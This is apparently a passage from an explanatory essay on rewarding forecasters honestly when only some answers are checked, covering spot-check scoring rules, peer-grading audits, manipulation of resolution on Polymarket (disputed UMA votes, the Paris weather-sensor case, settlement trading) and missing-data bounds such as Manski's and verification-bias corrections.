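Meir and colleagues say that the same is true if unchecked students get a fixed bonus on top of their reported grade, but their proof works only without a bonus. With a bonus of 0.25, students will be honest if the check probability follows the corresponding equation, rising from zero for a report of 0 to about 92% for a report of 1.

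Their own solution changes both payments so that the *average* over checked and unchecked cases is a proper score. It uses only the average result of the retest, so it also works for the doctor's yes-or-no outcomes. The hospital checks each patient with probability r, equal to the doctor's forecast. It pays 0.25 + r if there is no check and 2y − 0.75 if there is one. The doctor expects

r(2p − 0.75) + (1 − r)(0.25 + r) = 0.25 + p² − (r − p)²,

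and so does best by reporting p. For a patient with a 50% risk, honesty earns 0.50 and a report of 80% earns 0.41.

Unlike inverse-probability payment, this scheme never pays more than 1.25, even though the nurse rarely visits low-risk patients. But the doctor must accept a loss of 0.75 when the nurse visits and the patient is well. If the patients' risks are spread evenly, the nurse must also visit half of them. Meir and colleagues have versions that need fewer checks but larger penalties. To check a tenth as often, the hospital would need to be able to fine the doctor almost 100.

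### Follow-up questions

A report can also affect what the forecaster is asked next. *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions*, a 2017 course project by Ling and Manek, gives the example of an expert, Bob, who reports the probability that one stock index will beat another over the next week. His answer sets the chances of two follow-up questions. If he gives the first index a 70% chance, he has a 70% chance of being asked about Amazon and Google and a 30% chance of being asked about Twitter and Alibaba.

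Bob is certain of the answer to the Amazon question but has no idea about the other, so he expects a score of 0 on the Amazon question and −0.5 on the other. If the questioner adds up ordinary quadratic scores, Bob does best by raising his first answer by 12.5 percentage points, so he reports 62.5% when he believes 50%. He accepts a slightly worse expected score on the first question for a better chance that the second is the Amazon question.

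Ling and Manek suggest multiplying the first question's score by a large number α, which they show limits the distortion to 1/(2α). They say that keeping it below five percentage points takes an α of about 100, but by their own bound 10 is enough. The difference matters when there are several rounds, because the weights multiply. They calculate that if the last of four questions pays one cent, the first has to pay $10,000. With an α of 10, it has to pay only $10.

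They also give an exact solution, which multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. Let qᵢ be the probability that Bob gives to option i, which is also the chance of follow-up question i, and let Sᵢ be his score on that question, on a scale with no negative values. He receives (2 − qᵢ)(1 + Sᵢ) if option i turns out to be right, and −qᵢ(1 + Sᵢ) if it doesn't. If he believes that option i has probability pᵢ, and that the follow-up's answer doesn't depend on the first question's, he expects the sum over the options of

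[pᵢ² − (qᵢ − pᵢ)²] × (1 + the score he expects on question i).

Bob gets the most from every term by reporting qᵢ = pᵢ, however easy or hard he finds the follow-up questions, and the questioner doesn't need to know which he finds easy. Ling and Manek admit that the rule is hard to explain to a layman, so people may not respond to it as the theory predicts. Inverse-probability payment is easier to explain. It divides the follow-up's score by the chance of asking it, so Bob's first answer no longer affects the score he expects from the second round, as long as both questions keep some chance of being asked.

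### Targeted or uniform checks

The case for targeting is that it finds more problems per check. Suppose the nurse's visits also reveal missed diagnoses. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have a relapse risk of at least 80%, and one in five of those has a missed diagnosis, compared with one in fifty of the rest. Visiting all of the high-risk patients and a tenth of the others takes 190 visits and finds about 22 missed diagnoses. Visiting 190 patients chosen at random would find about seven.

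But this assumes the doctor's forecasts stay the same. If unchecked answers earn full marks and the doctor reports 79% for the high-risk patients, the nurse makes 100 visits and finds about four missed diagnoses, which is no better per visit than choosing patients at random.

Targeting can also strengthen incentives if the checker sets the checking rates and payments together. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) shows this for students who grade each other's essays as good or poor. In one example, 80% of essays are good, and students and teaching assistants each judge an essay correctly 90% of the time. A student earns a reward only if an assistant checks the essay and agrees with the grade. The reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading.

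A student who reads nothing and always answers "good" agrees with the assistant 74% of the time, compared with 82% for one who reads every essay. With a uniform check rate, as in the earlier design by Gao and colleagues, the assistant has to mark half of the essays for this small difference to make reading worth the effort. Zarkoob and colleagues instead check about 29% of "poor" grades and 10% of "good" ones, which makes always answering "good" earn much less without making always answering "poor" earn more. With three students grading each essay, the assistant marks 18% of the essays.

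The mechanism does not always use a mark that the assistant has already made. If one student grades an essay "poor" and another grades it "good", the assistant may mark the essay to check the first student but will usually not use that mark to check the second. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using every mark to check every student would increase the assistant's total work. They also prove that the best check rate for a student depends only on the grade that student gives, so there is no benefit to checking more often where graders disagree. Both results assume that there are only two grades and that the share of good essays is known.

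In practice, people often target checks less formally. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a peer-grading system that assigns spot checks at random by default, but instructors can set it to target high grades. Teaching assistants can also add checks, for example where graders disagree. Nobody can divide by the probability of these extra checks, because it is unknown. If students lose marks in them, they have a reason to give whatever grade they expect the others to give. The survey *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023) cites work by Wang, An and Jiang on choosing checks to make the reviews as accurate as possible.

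An overseer could try to avoid the problem by checking reports that look dishonest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert who gets a fixed salary and whose chance of failing an audit rises with the distance between the report and the truth. The expert then does best by reporting honestly. But an overseer who could tell how far each forecast was from the truth would have little need for the forecaster. Chan acknowledges that the approach assumes some knowledge of the true probability, and that an inaccurate forecast can look just as plausible as an accurate one.

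The hospital can get most of the benefit of targeting by separating the visits from the payments. The nurse still visits every patient with a forecast of 80% or more and a tenth of the others, but a lottery lets only one in ten of the high-risk visits count towards the doctor's pay. Every forecast then has a 10% chance of being scored, whatever the doctor reports, and the nurse still finds the missed diagnoses. The doctor's incentive is weaker for high-risk patients, because the hospital discards nine-tenths of their scores. The scheme also requires the doctor to be indifferent to visits that don't affect pay. If a missed diagnosis is embarrassing or leads to a reprimand, the doctor still has a reason to report 79%.

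## Acting on whether and how a question resolves

A lottery can fix the chance that a forecast counts towards the doctor's pay, but the doctor may still be able to influence whether and how the question resolves. Suppose the doctor has forecast a 90% risk of relapse for a patient, and the patient is still well. The doctor could improve the score by causing a relapse, for example by stopping the patient's medicine. The doctor could also keep the question from resolving by writing down a wrong address so that the nurse never finds the patient. Or the doctor could change the answer the nurse records, by arguing that one bad week counts as a relapse or by tampering with a test.

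Changing the event to make a forecast come true can harm other people. France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, warns in *Prediction market platforms* that people who can influence an event they can bet on have a financial incentive to cause harm, such as sabotage in sport or violence in a conflict. A published forecast can also change the event without any further act by the forecaster. Blocking the resolution or changing the recorded answer leaves the event unchanged, and both are often easier. For example, losing someone's address is easier than making them ill. Changing the recorded answer also leaves the hospital with a false record of what happened.

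### What resolution is worth

Let the hospital pay c = 0.8 for any question that never resolves. Before the outcome is known, an honest doctor expects G(p) from a resolution, so resolution is worth

G(p) − c.

At p = 0.5 the doctor's expected gain from resolution is 0.75 − 0.80, a loss of 0.05. At p = 0.95 it is about 0.15. These amounts are small, but they grow as news arrives. Once the doctor has reported 90% and can't revise it, the doctor will receive 0.99 if the patient relapses and 0.19 if the patient stays healthy. If the doctor's belief has since moved to p, resolution yields 0.19 + 0.8p on average, which is less than 0.8 when p is below about 76%.

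When the doctor learns that the patient is well, voiding the question is worth 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61, about twelve times what it is worth to the doctor with a coin-flip forecast. Getting the nurse to record a relapse is worth more, 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.80. In general, reversing the recorded answer after a forecast fails is worth 2r − 1 for any report r above 50%, so confident forecasters have the most to gain.

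A forecaster who expects to have this power will also report differently from the start. If the doctor can get half of all failed forecasts voided, failed forecasts resolve half as often as successful ones. This is outcome-dependent resolution again, and a doctor who believes 70% does best by reporting 82%. If the doctor can void every failed forecast, the best report is 100% or 0%, whichever is closer to the belief.

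Influence over the nurse's reading also distorts the report. Suppose the nurse is undecided about a fifth of patients, whatever their true condition, and accepts the doctor's opinion on those. A doctor who thinks a relapse is 70% likely, and plans to argue that one occurred, expects the nurse to record a relapse with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The doctor therefore reports 76%, which is an honest forecast of what the nurse will record, but the hospital wanted a forecast of the patient's health.

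### Indifference and honesty

The hospital might try to remove the motive by letting the default payment depend on the report. For an honest doctor to be indifferent to resolution at every belief, an unresolved question has to pay exactly what the doctor expected from resolving it, which is G(r). But G(r) is higher for more confident reports, and the doctor can collect it without being right. If a fixed share a of questions resolves, the doctor expects

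a[G(p) − (r − p)²] + (1 − a)G(r).

Now let a doctor with a belief above 50% exaggerate by a small amount ε. The expected score from a check falls by ε², which costs aε² overall. The payment for unresolved questions rises by about (2p − 1)ε, which adds (1 − a)(2p − 1)ε. When ε is small, ε² is much smaller than ε, so a slight exaggeration always pays unless every question resolves. For check rates above one half, the best report is

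r = ½ + a(p − ½)/(2a − 1),

up to a limit of 100% (or down to 0%). A doctor who believes 70% reports 72.5% if nine questions in ten resolve, and gains only 0.0005 by it. If three in four resolve, the doctor reports 80%. At any check rate of 62.5% or less, the best report is 100%. At a check rate of 10%, reporting 100% earns 0.97 on average and honesty earns 0.79. So the scheme does little harm when nearly everything resolves and fails completely when little does.

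Using another strictly proper rule wouldn't help. Its curve G must also bend upwards everywhere, so it can be flat at one belief at most. At every other belief, a small misreport raises the payment for unresolved questions.

The hospital can get both indifference and honesty by also changing what a check pays. It pays G(r) immediately and, if a check takes place, adds

[1 − (y − r)² − G(r)] / a.

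The bracket is the difference between the actual score and the score an honest forecaster would have expected. It averages zero for an honest doctor, who therefore has no reason to prefer or avoid a check. The expected total is G(p) − (r − p)², which is highest when the report r equals the belief p, so the doctor does best by reporting honestly. If an honest doctor believes a relapse is 70% likely and the chance of a check is 10%, the doctor receives 0.79 at once, gains another 1.2 if a check finds a relapse, and loses 2.8 if it finds the patient well.

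But this works only if the doctor can't change the check rate. A doctor who can prevent every check will report 100%, lose the patient's address and take the full payment of 1. Even a doctor who reported honestly has a motive to interfere after a forecast fails, and that motive is now much stronger because 2.8 depends on whether the nurse finds the patient.

Scoring "unresolved" as a possible outcome, which helped when the doctor had no influence, has the same weakness. The doctor can predict with certainty that the hospital will learn nothing, make sure of it, and get a perfect score.

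### Vague forecasts

A forecaster can also avoid resolution by wording a prediction so that nobody can check it. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on how to resolve forecasts, describes a pundit who predicts "increased Chinese aggression this year" and gives themselves high marks whatever happens. A checkable version would be that someone will die in a confrontation between countries in the South China Sea by the end of the year.

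The vague version gives the pundit something like the doctor's power to void every failure. If tensions rise, the pundit can say the prediction came true, and if they don't, that the aggression was subtle or is still to come. Someone who can't be proved wrong benefits most from sounding certain, so we should expect vague claims to be delivered confidently.

Exact questions don't stop people from making excuses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political experts' forecasts, and described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) how experts defended the ones that failed. They said the event had almost happened, would still happen, or had been prevented by an unforeseeable shock. Some of these defences may have been correct, since even a good forecaster should be wrong about one in ten forecasts made at 90%. But people rarely volunteer that a successful forecast was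 almost wrong, so a judge who accepts such arguments will excuse failures without discounting successes. Tetlock had asked about outcomes he could score, so the experts' excuses didn't have to change their results.

The people who write questions can't foresee every case either. *Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts detailed rules, which forecasters usually prefer, with general principles, which help the resolver stay close to what the reader wanted to know. It suggests naming the final decision-maker in advance and using the question's intent to settle ambiguous wording, but not to override clear wording. A commenter objects that wording can be clear to one person and unclear to another. If so, the resolver has to decide whether the wording is ambiguous before deciding how to interpret it, and a forecaster with a lot at stake can try to influence both decisions.

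Naming an exact source doesn't always help. A question about "the number published by source X" may not resolve properly if source X stops publishing. A question about "the best published estimate" could still be resolved, but somebody would have to choose the best one.

### Disputed rulings on Polymarket

On Polymarket, an online betting site, people trade shares in the answers to questions. A Yes share pays $1 if the question resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, so its price serves as a forecast. The doctor could gain at most 1 per question from a false answer, but a trader's gain grows with the number of shares they hold.

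The trader doesn't need to have made a bad forecast. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that shares in the losing answer may cost almost nothing once the truth is clear, and someone can buy them and then try to get a false ruling. If the shares cost two cents each, 100,000 of them cost $2,000 and would pay $100,000 after a false ruling. Ignoring the cost of influencing the ruling, the purchase is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 2%.

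Polymarket leaves disputed questions to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750. The answer stands if nobody challenges it, but repeated challenges lead to a vote, in which people with more tokens at stake have more votes. Voters who don't pick the winning answer lose some of their tokens, even if that answer is false, so a voter who expects the others to vote for a false answer has a reason to join them.

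In March 2025, traders disputed a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. According to CoinDesk (2025), the price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not announced an agreement. The question resolved Yes. Liu and colleagues put the trading volume at about $7 million and treat the ruling as plainly wrong. Many users suspected that a large holder of UMA tokens had forced the ruling through. If so, the holder changed the recorded answer without affecting the event itself. Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected but said it was not a "market failure" that called for refunds.

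In the most famous dispute, traders bet in 2025 on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and he then appeared in an outfit that might or might not have counted as one. Some traders argued about the jacket and trousers themselves, while others said that only the press coverage mattered. DL News quoted a UMA community member who argued on the chat platform Discord that, under the rules, the question was whether the media believed it was a suit. Shortly before the final ruling, 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that more than $160 million depended on the definition.

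The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the question first resolved Yes, but after nine days and several disputes the final answer was No. Of the $242 million in total trading, more than 57% (nearly $140 million) took place in the last six days, when the event was over and the market should already have been settled. By then the price was mostly a forecast of how the token holders would vote. This doesn't prove that anyone corrupted the vote, because reasonable people could read the rules either way. But the unclear rule gave everyone with a position a reason to argue for one reading.

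A similar dispute arose in 2026 over whether Strategy, a company that holds a lot of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Liu and colleagues note that it sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards. The Defiant put the market at $85 million. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported No in the final vote and that Polymarket upheld the result. A vote this one-sided might mean that the rules were clear or that voters followed the largest holders to avoid a penalty, and the vote count alone can't show which.

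### Judges with a stake in the answer

*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket questions had led to disputes in 2026 by May. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's analysis of the voting records, which found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the answer. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

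A voter with a conflict of interest may still vote honestly, and a small holder's vote may not matter. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcomes. He had earlier told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are generally viewed with suspicion. Polymarket said that in the previous twelve months, only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote.

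Most of the disputes that reach a vote also seem to be routine. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 past votes and found that 54% ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the question was ready to resolve. Another 25% ended in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". Proposing an answer too early may be an honest mistake, although the Ukraine dispute also began with an early proposal.

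One prominent voter admitted to regularly voting on questions in which they held a position, and argued that the only alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". This argument has some merit, because people who have bet on a question have usually read its rules and followed the news. But this is a reason to pay neutral people to do the same reading.

### Tampering with the evidence

Even an impartial resolver will give a false answer if someone has altered the evidence. In April 2026, Polymarket was settling bets on Paris's daily high temperature using readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April, and rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April. Bets on the two days' temperatures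 totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's contracts attracted more than double the usual volume.

One trader bet $119 that the temperature would exceed about 18°C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The profit was 180 times the stake, so the market had given the bet about a 0.6% chance of winning. No other weather station in the area recorded the spike. Users speculated that someone had used a lighter or a hairdryer, and the French weather service inspected its equipment and complained to the police. The Paris public prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026).

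If the suspicions are correct, someone rigged Polymarket bets on the weather in Paris by changing the reading of a sensor at an airport. According to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, one user gained around $34,000, and there was no sign that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. Tampering with the first sensor again would then have been pointless, but the bets still depended on a single device.

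People can also try to influence the reporters whose stories a resolver may rely on. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Changing the story might have changed a ruling, even though it couldn't have changed where the missiles landed. It could also have misled other readers. The damage in Paris might also have spread beyond the bets, since pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's readings.

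Some questions depend on a number that traders can move legally and quickly. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February 2026, pays out if the price of bitcoin is higher at the end of five minutes than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds before each contract closed. After the launch, the net flow of orders in those seconds rose by about 50%. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

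This falls between changing the event and changing the evidence, because the price really did move, but only for long enough to settle a bet. Dai and colleagues examined the tenth of contracts with the most unusual bursts of late trading. When a burst went against a side that the market had given a 90–100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary periods. They identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods over two months and broke even in other periods. They selected these accounts by profit, so a few may have been lucky. But traders who were only protecting themselves against a loss would have had little reason to trade when the bet was almost decided.

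### Independent resolvers and better sources

Resolvers should have no position in the questions they decide, and neither should anyone who pays them. Kalshi, a regulated US competitor of Polymarket, settles disputes itself. This keeps bettors from voting on their own bets, but its staff have to do the work and everyone has to trust them.

Liu and colleagues propose to keep the voting but add a review. Voters put money at stake, and anyone who thinks the voters chose a false answer can appeal to a trusted second panel. The panel doesn't reverse the ruling, so winners get their money quickly. It can take the stakes of those who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate people who lost money because of it.

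They also estimate what it would cost to get enough people to read the evidence. If reading it costs the average voter $1 in time and effort, a reward of about $120 would be enough for 99% of the markets that their system could secure. If it costs $4, the reward would need to be about $480, still less than one $750 bond. This weakens the argument for relying on bettors on the grounds that nobody else would bother to read the evidence. However, the $1 and $4 figures correspond to only 5 and 20 minutes of work. In the simulation, the cheapest way to secure a market was also often to recruit one or a few large voters, so the reward would do little to spread voting power.

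Their proof also assumes that every question has a correct answer that voters can find. Taking money from people who gave the wrong answer makes no sense if nobody can tell which answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues leave ambiguous markets, like the one on Zelensky's suit, to be prevented by clearer question wording.

Language models might take over some of the reading. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests using them to interpret the rules and check dates, leaving truly ambiguous cases to people. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) considers the same idea for UMA's disputes, noting that a few token holders could sway a vote if power is concentrated or turnout is low. A language model has no financial stake in the answer, but tampered evidence, such as a reading from a heated thermometer, would mislead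 it as easily as it would mislead a person.

Using several sources protects against tampering if nobody can move them all. If the question had used the median of three Paris weather stations, a spike at one would have had little or no effect. An average would be less safe, since a false rise of 5°C at one station would still add 1.7°C. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets*, reports that Kalshi will use an outside weather company's data to verify some of its markets. Whether that data is harder to tamper with depends on how many instruments are used to produce each number.

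The Bitcoin contract already used an average price from the major exchanges, but this wasn't enough, because Bitcoin trades at nearly the same price everywhere and pushing the price on the largest exchange can move it on the others too. Averaging over time worked much better. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds, which cut the effect of a push in the last ten seconds to a sixth. Using the same method as before, Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000.

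Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because accounts chosen for their past profits will include some that were just lucky. But the bursts of trading also largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer changed who won. A longer contract helps for a similar reason. Late trading rose by only about 7% at the close of the fifteen-minute version, with no detectable effect on the price.

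### Rules for voided questions

No fixed payment can make an honest forecaster indifferent to whether a question resolves, but the questioner can choose who has a reason to interfere by setting the size of the payment. This table shows what the doctor gains by voiding a question under different default payments. A negative number means the doctor would rather the question resolved.

| Payment for a voided question | 50% forecast, outcome unknown | 95% forecast, outcome unknown | 90% forecast that has failed |
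|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.95 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| G(r) | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

If the payment for a voided question is zero, nobody gains by voiding it, even after a bad miss, because the quadratic score never falls below zero. For scored forecasts, this is the safest choice against people who lose addresses. But honest forecasters lose out whenever a question fails for innocent reasons, and everyone has a reason to push for a ruling on questions that the resolver ought to void. It also doesn't stop the doctor from arguing for the wrong answer. A betting site can't easily copy it, since paying nothing to either side would mean keeping everyone's money.

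However forecasters are paid, the questioner should write down beforehand what will void a question and who decides. Otherwise, people who are about to lose have a reason to complain until somebody withdraws it. Platforms sometimes remove live questions. *Polymarket removes contract allowing users to wager on fate of Cornell students* (Cohen, 2026) describes one about whether any of seven men accused of rape would face a felony sex-crime charge. Polymarket removed it more than three months before it was due to close, after more than $450,000 of trading. There were good reasons not to offer such a bet, and a review before it opened would have avoided the need to cancel it.

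### Limits on stakes and secret checks

Interference isn't worthwhile if it costs more than it can earn. Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule for votes. If an attacker needs a share α of the voting stake to control the result, and can gain at most π from a false answer, the total stake should be at least π/α. The rule also requires that the attacker lose their stake if a review finds the answer false. UMA's threshold is 65%, so a total stake of $10 million would protect a market in which an attacker could gain up to $6.5 million.

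They compared UMA's stakes with the money riding on 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions and found the stakes too small to deter an attack on 24 of them. The count is rough because it assumes that an attacker could capture all the money in the market, which overstates the danger, and that every token holder would vote, which overstates the protection. UMA is in any case less safe than the calculation suggests, because an attacker who wins the vote doesn't lose the stake.

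A platform could instead limit bets so that the possible gain stays below the cost of corrupting the answer. The limit would have to apply to winnings, because a cap on stakes would have allowed the $119 Paris bet. The platform would also have to verify its customers' identities, or one person could get around the limit by opening many accounts. The ANJ found that Polymarket had no system for verifying the identity of its French and European users. Lower limits also give people less reason to do the research that makes a market's forecasts useful.

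Questioners who check only some answers can also protect themselves by keeping their choice secret until the last moment. Suppose the doctor knows that a 90% forecast has failed, but not whether the nurse will visit. With a default payment of 0.8 and a 10% chance of a visit, hiding the patient gains the doctor only 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.061 on average. If the doctor hears about the visit the day before, hiding the patient gains the full 0.61. The hospital should therefore draw the names on the morning of the visits and send the nurse out immediately, with addresses the doctor has had no chance to change.

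## What a record of checked forecasts can show

Even if nobody tampers, the hospital learns only some patients' outcomes by the end of the year. For simplicity, suppose the doctor now answers yes or no to whether each patient will relapse. The hospital checks 10% of the answers and finds that 95% of those are right. The doctor's accuracy across all patients could be different, because the checked patients may differ from the others or the doctor may have taken more care with their forecasts.

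### Missing at random

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that left gaps in the data. The central condition is that the data are *missing at random*. For forecasts, let V stand for everything the hospital has on file about every case, checked or not, such as the doctor's answer and the patient's address. Outcomes are missing at random if

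Pr(check | V, y) = Pr(check | V),

so that among patients with identical files, those who relapse are as likely to get a check as those who stay well. If the chance of a check still depends on the outcome after the hospital has allowed for V, the outcomes are *missing not at random*.

This condition concerns what the checker has recorded, unlike the similar independence condition, which concerns what the forecaster knows and does. If a nurse visits every patient with a forecast of 80% or more and a random tenth of the others, the doctor has a reason to misreport, but the outcomes are still missing at random because the forecasts are on file.

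The hospital can't tell from its checked cases whether the condition holds. When it mostly waited for patients to come back, it learned of 150 relapses and 70 recoveries among 1,000 patients, of whom 300 had actually relapsed. It would expect the same counts if 682 had relapsed and every patient had a 22% chance of being checked, in which case the outcomes would be missing at random.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that any model in which data are missing not at random has a counterpart in which they are missing at random, and that the two fit the observed data equally well. The models differ only in their predictions for unobserved cases. An analyst can still test one explanation against the other within a particular family of models, but can't use the data to establish that the family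 is the right one.

### Worst-case bounds

One response is to assume nothing about the unchecked answers. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the range that remains. If the hospital checks a share a of the answers and a share h of those are right, overall accuracy lies between

ah and ah + (1 − a).

The range runs from the case where every unchecked answer is wrong to the case where every one is right. With a = 0.1 and h = 0.95, the doctor's accuracy could be anything from 9.5% to 99.5%. Quadratic scores also lie between 0 and 1, so they can be bounded the same way. An average of 0.79 on the checked tenth allows an overall average between 0.079 and 0.979.

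The width of the range equals the share of answers that went unchecked, so a bigger record doesn't narrow it unless a larger share is checked. A hospital that checks 100,000 answers out of a million has as wide a range as one that checks 100 out of 1,000.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied these bounds to Illinois, New York and Italy. By 6 April 2020, health authorities had tested about 0.5% of the people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy, mostly people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. Without assumptions about the people who weren't tested, the range for the infection rate was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

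Manski and Molinari then added one assumption, that people who had been tested were at least as likely to be infected as people who hadn't. This narrowed the range for Illinois's infection rate to between 0.1% and 51.7%. Much of the remaining width came from possible test errors. Only 19.5% of those tested in Illinois were positive, but they allowed for up to 40% of the negative results being wrong. Even bounds this wide put Italy's death rate among everyone infected at no more than 8.6%, below the 12.5% among confirmed cases.

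### Assumptions a forecaster can break

The hospital can narrow its own range in the same way. This table shows what it could conclude from the doctor's record under different assumptions, and how a strategic doctor might make each assumption false.

| Assumption about the unchecked answers | Overall accuracy | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5–99.5% | Nothing |
| At most ten points less accurate than the checked ones | 86–99.5% | Reading no records where no visit is likely |
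| At least as accurate as the checked ones | 95–99.5% | Taking more care where a visit is likely |
| Exactly as accurate | 95% | Any response to a foreseen check |

It is reasonable to assume that unchecked answers are at least as accurate as checked ones when the checker goes after whatever looks doubtful and the forecaster doesn't know it. Such checks at the hospital are like testing people with symptoms, since both look where problems are more likely. But if a doctor foresees the checker's visits and prepares for them, the unchecked answers are at most as accurate as the checked ones, and overall accuracy could be anywhere from 9.5% to 95%. An overseer who still makes the first assumption will be confident that accuracy is at least 95% when it is at most 95%.

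Manski calls this trade-off the *Law of Decreasing Credibility*, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. The problem is worse with a strategic forecaster, because the assumption is about something the forecaster controls.

An analyst can ask how far an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) do this for loan applications to a large Australian bank in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. The bank observes defaults only on loans that it approved and the applicant accepted. An analysis that ignores this suggests that a standard credit score is more accurate for people with higher incomes. Rambachan and colleagues let the default rates of funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded details differ by a limited amount. They then report the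 "breakdown" level, which is how large that difference must be for the gap in accuracy between income groups to disappear.

Suppose the hospital needs the doctor to be right at least 90% of the time. Its conclusion fails if accuracy on the unchecked answers is below 89.4%, 5.6 points lower than on the checked ones. A bank might be able to judge from past experience whether a gap that large is plausible. Past experience is a poorer guide for the hospital because the doctor can widen the gap at any time by learning which patients the nurse skips.

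### Medical tests that only some patients have confirmed

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar gap for decades. A blood test for prostate cancer measures a protein called PSA, and doctors typically recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only for men whose PSA level is above some threshold. Researchers therefore learn little about the cancers that the blood test missed. This *verification bias* makes the blood test look better at catching cancer than it is.

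The nurse's rule has the same effect. Suppose the doctor estimates a relapse risk of at least 80% for 100 of 1,000 patients. The nurse visits all 100 and finds that 85 relapsed. The nurse also visits a random 90 of the other 900 and finds nine relapses. On the raw record, the doctor flagged 85 of the 94 known relapses, or 90%. But the nurse visited only a tenth of the second group, so nine relapses there imply about 90 in the whole group. The doctor therefore flagged about 85 of 175 relapses, or 49%.

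This is essentially the correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. For each test result, it takes the share of verified patients who have the disease and applies it to the unverified patients, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* used it on a needle test for breast cancer. The test's estimated *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it catches, fell from 97% to 86%, while its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears, hardly changed.

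The correction assumes that only the test result and chance determine who gets the definitive test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that, in that case, the raw record at least gives an unbiased figure for how often a positive result is right. In the example, the share of flagged patients who relapsed is 85% with or without the correction. If doctors also refer patients for other reasons, such as how ill they look, that figure can be wrong too.

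The correction also needs enough missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, finds that these methods perform poorly when there are few such cases. If only nine of the 900 low-risk patients had relapsed, there would be a 39% chance that the nurse visited none of them, and the corrected record would then wrongly show that the doctor never misses a relapse.

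The correction can still be accurate when the doctor reports strategically. If the doctor reports 79% for high-risk patients to avoid visits, the nurse's random tenth will find many of their relapses, and the corrected figure will accurately show that the doctor flags very few. But the correction fails if the doctor knows which low-risk patients are in the random tenth and reads the full records of only those. The nurse will then find almost no missed relapses, and multiplying that count by ten will give a figure close to zero even if the doctor missed many relapses among the other patients.

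### Bail decisions and selective labels

When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a paper on how to compare judges with an algorithm that predicts who will fail to appear. Outcomes exist only for defendants whom some judge released, and judges see things in court that are not recorded in the file. The problem is common in evaluating AI systems because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data usually come from the decisions that the new system is supposed to improve.

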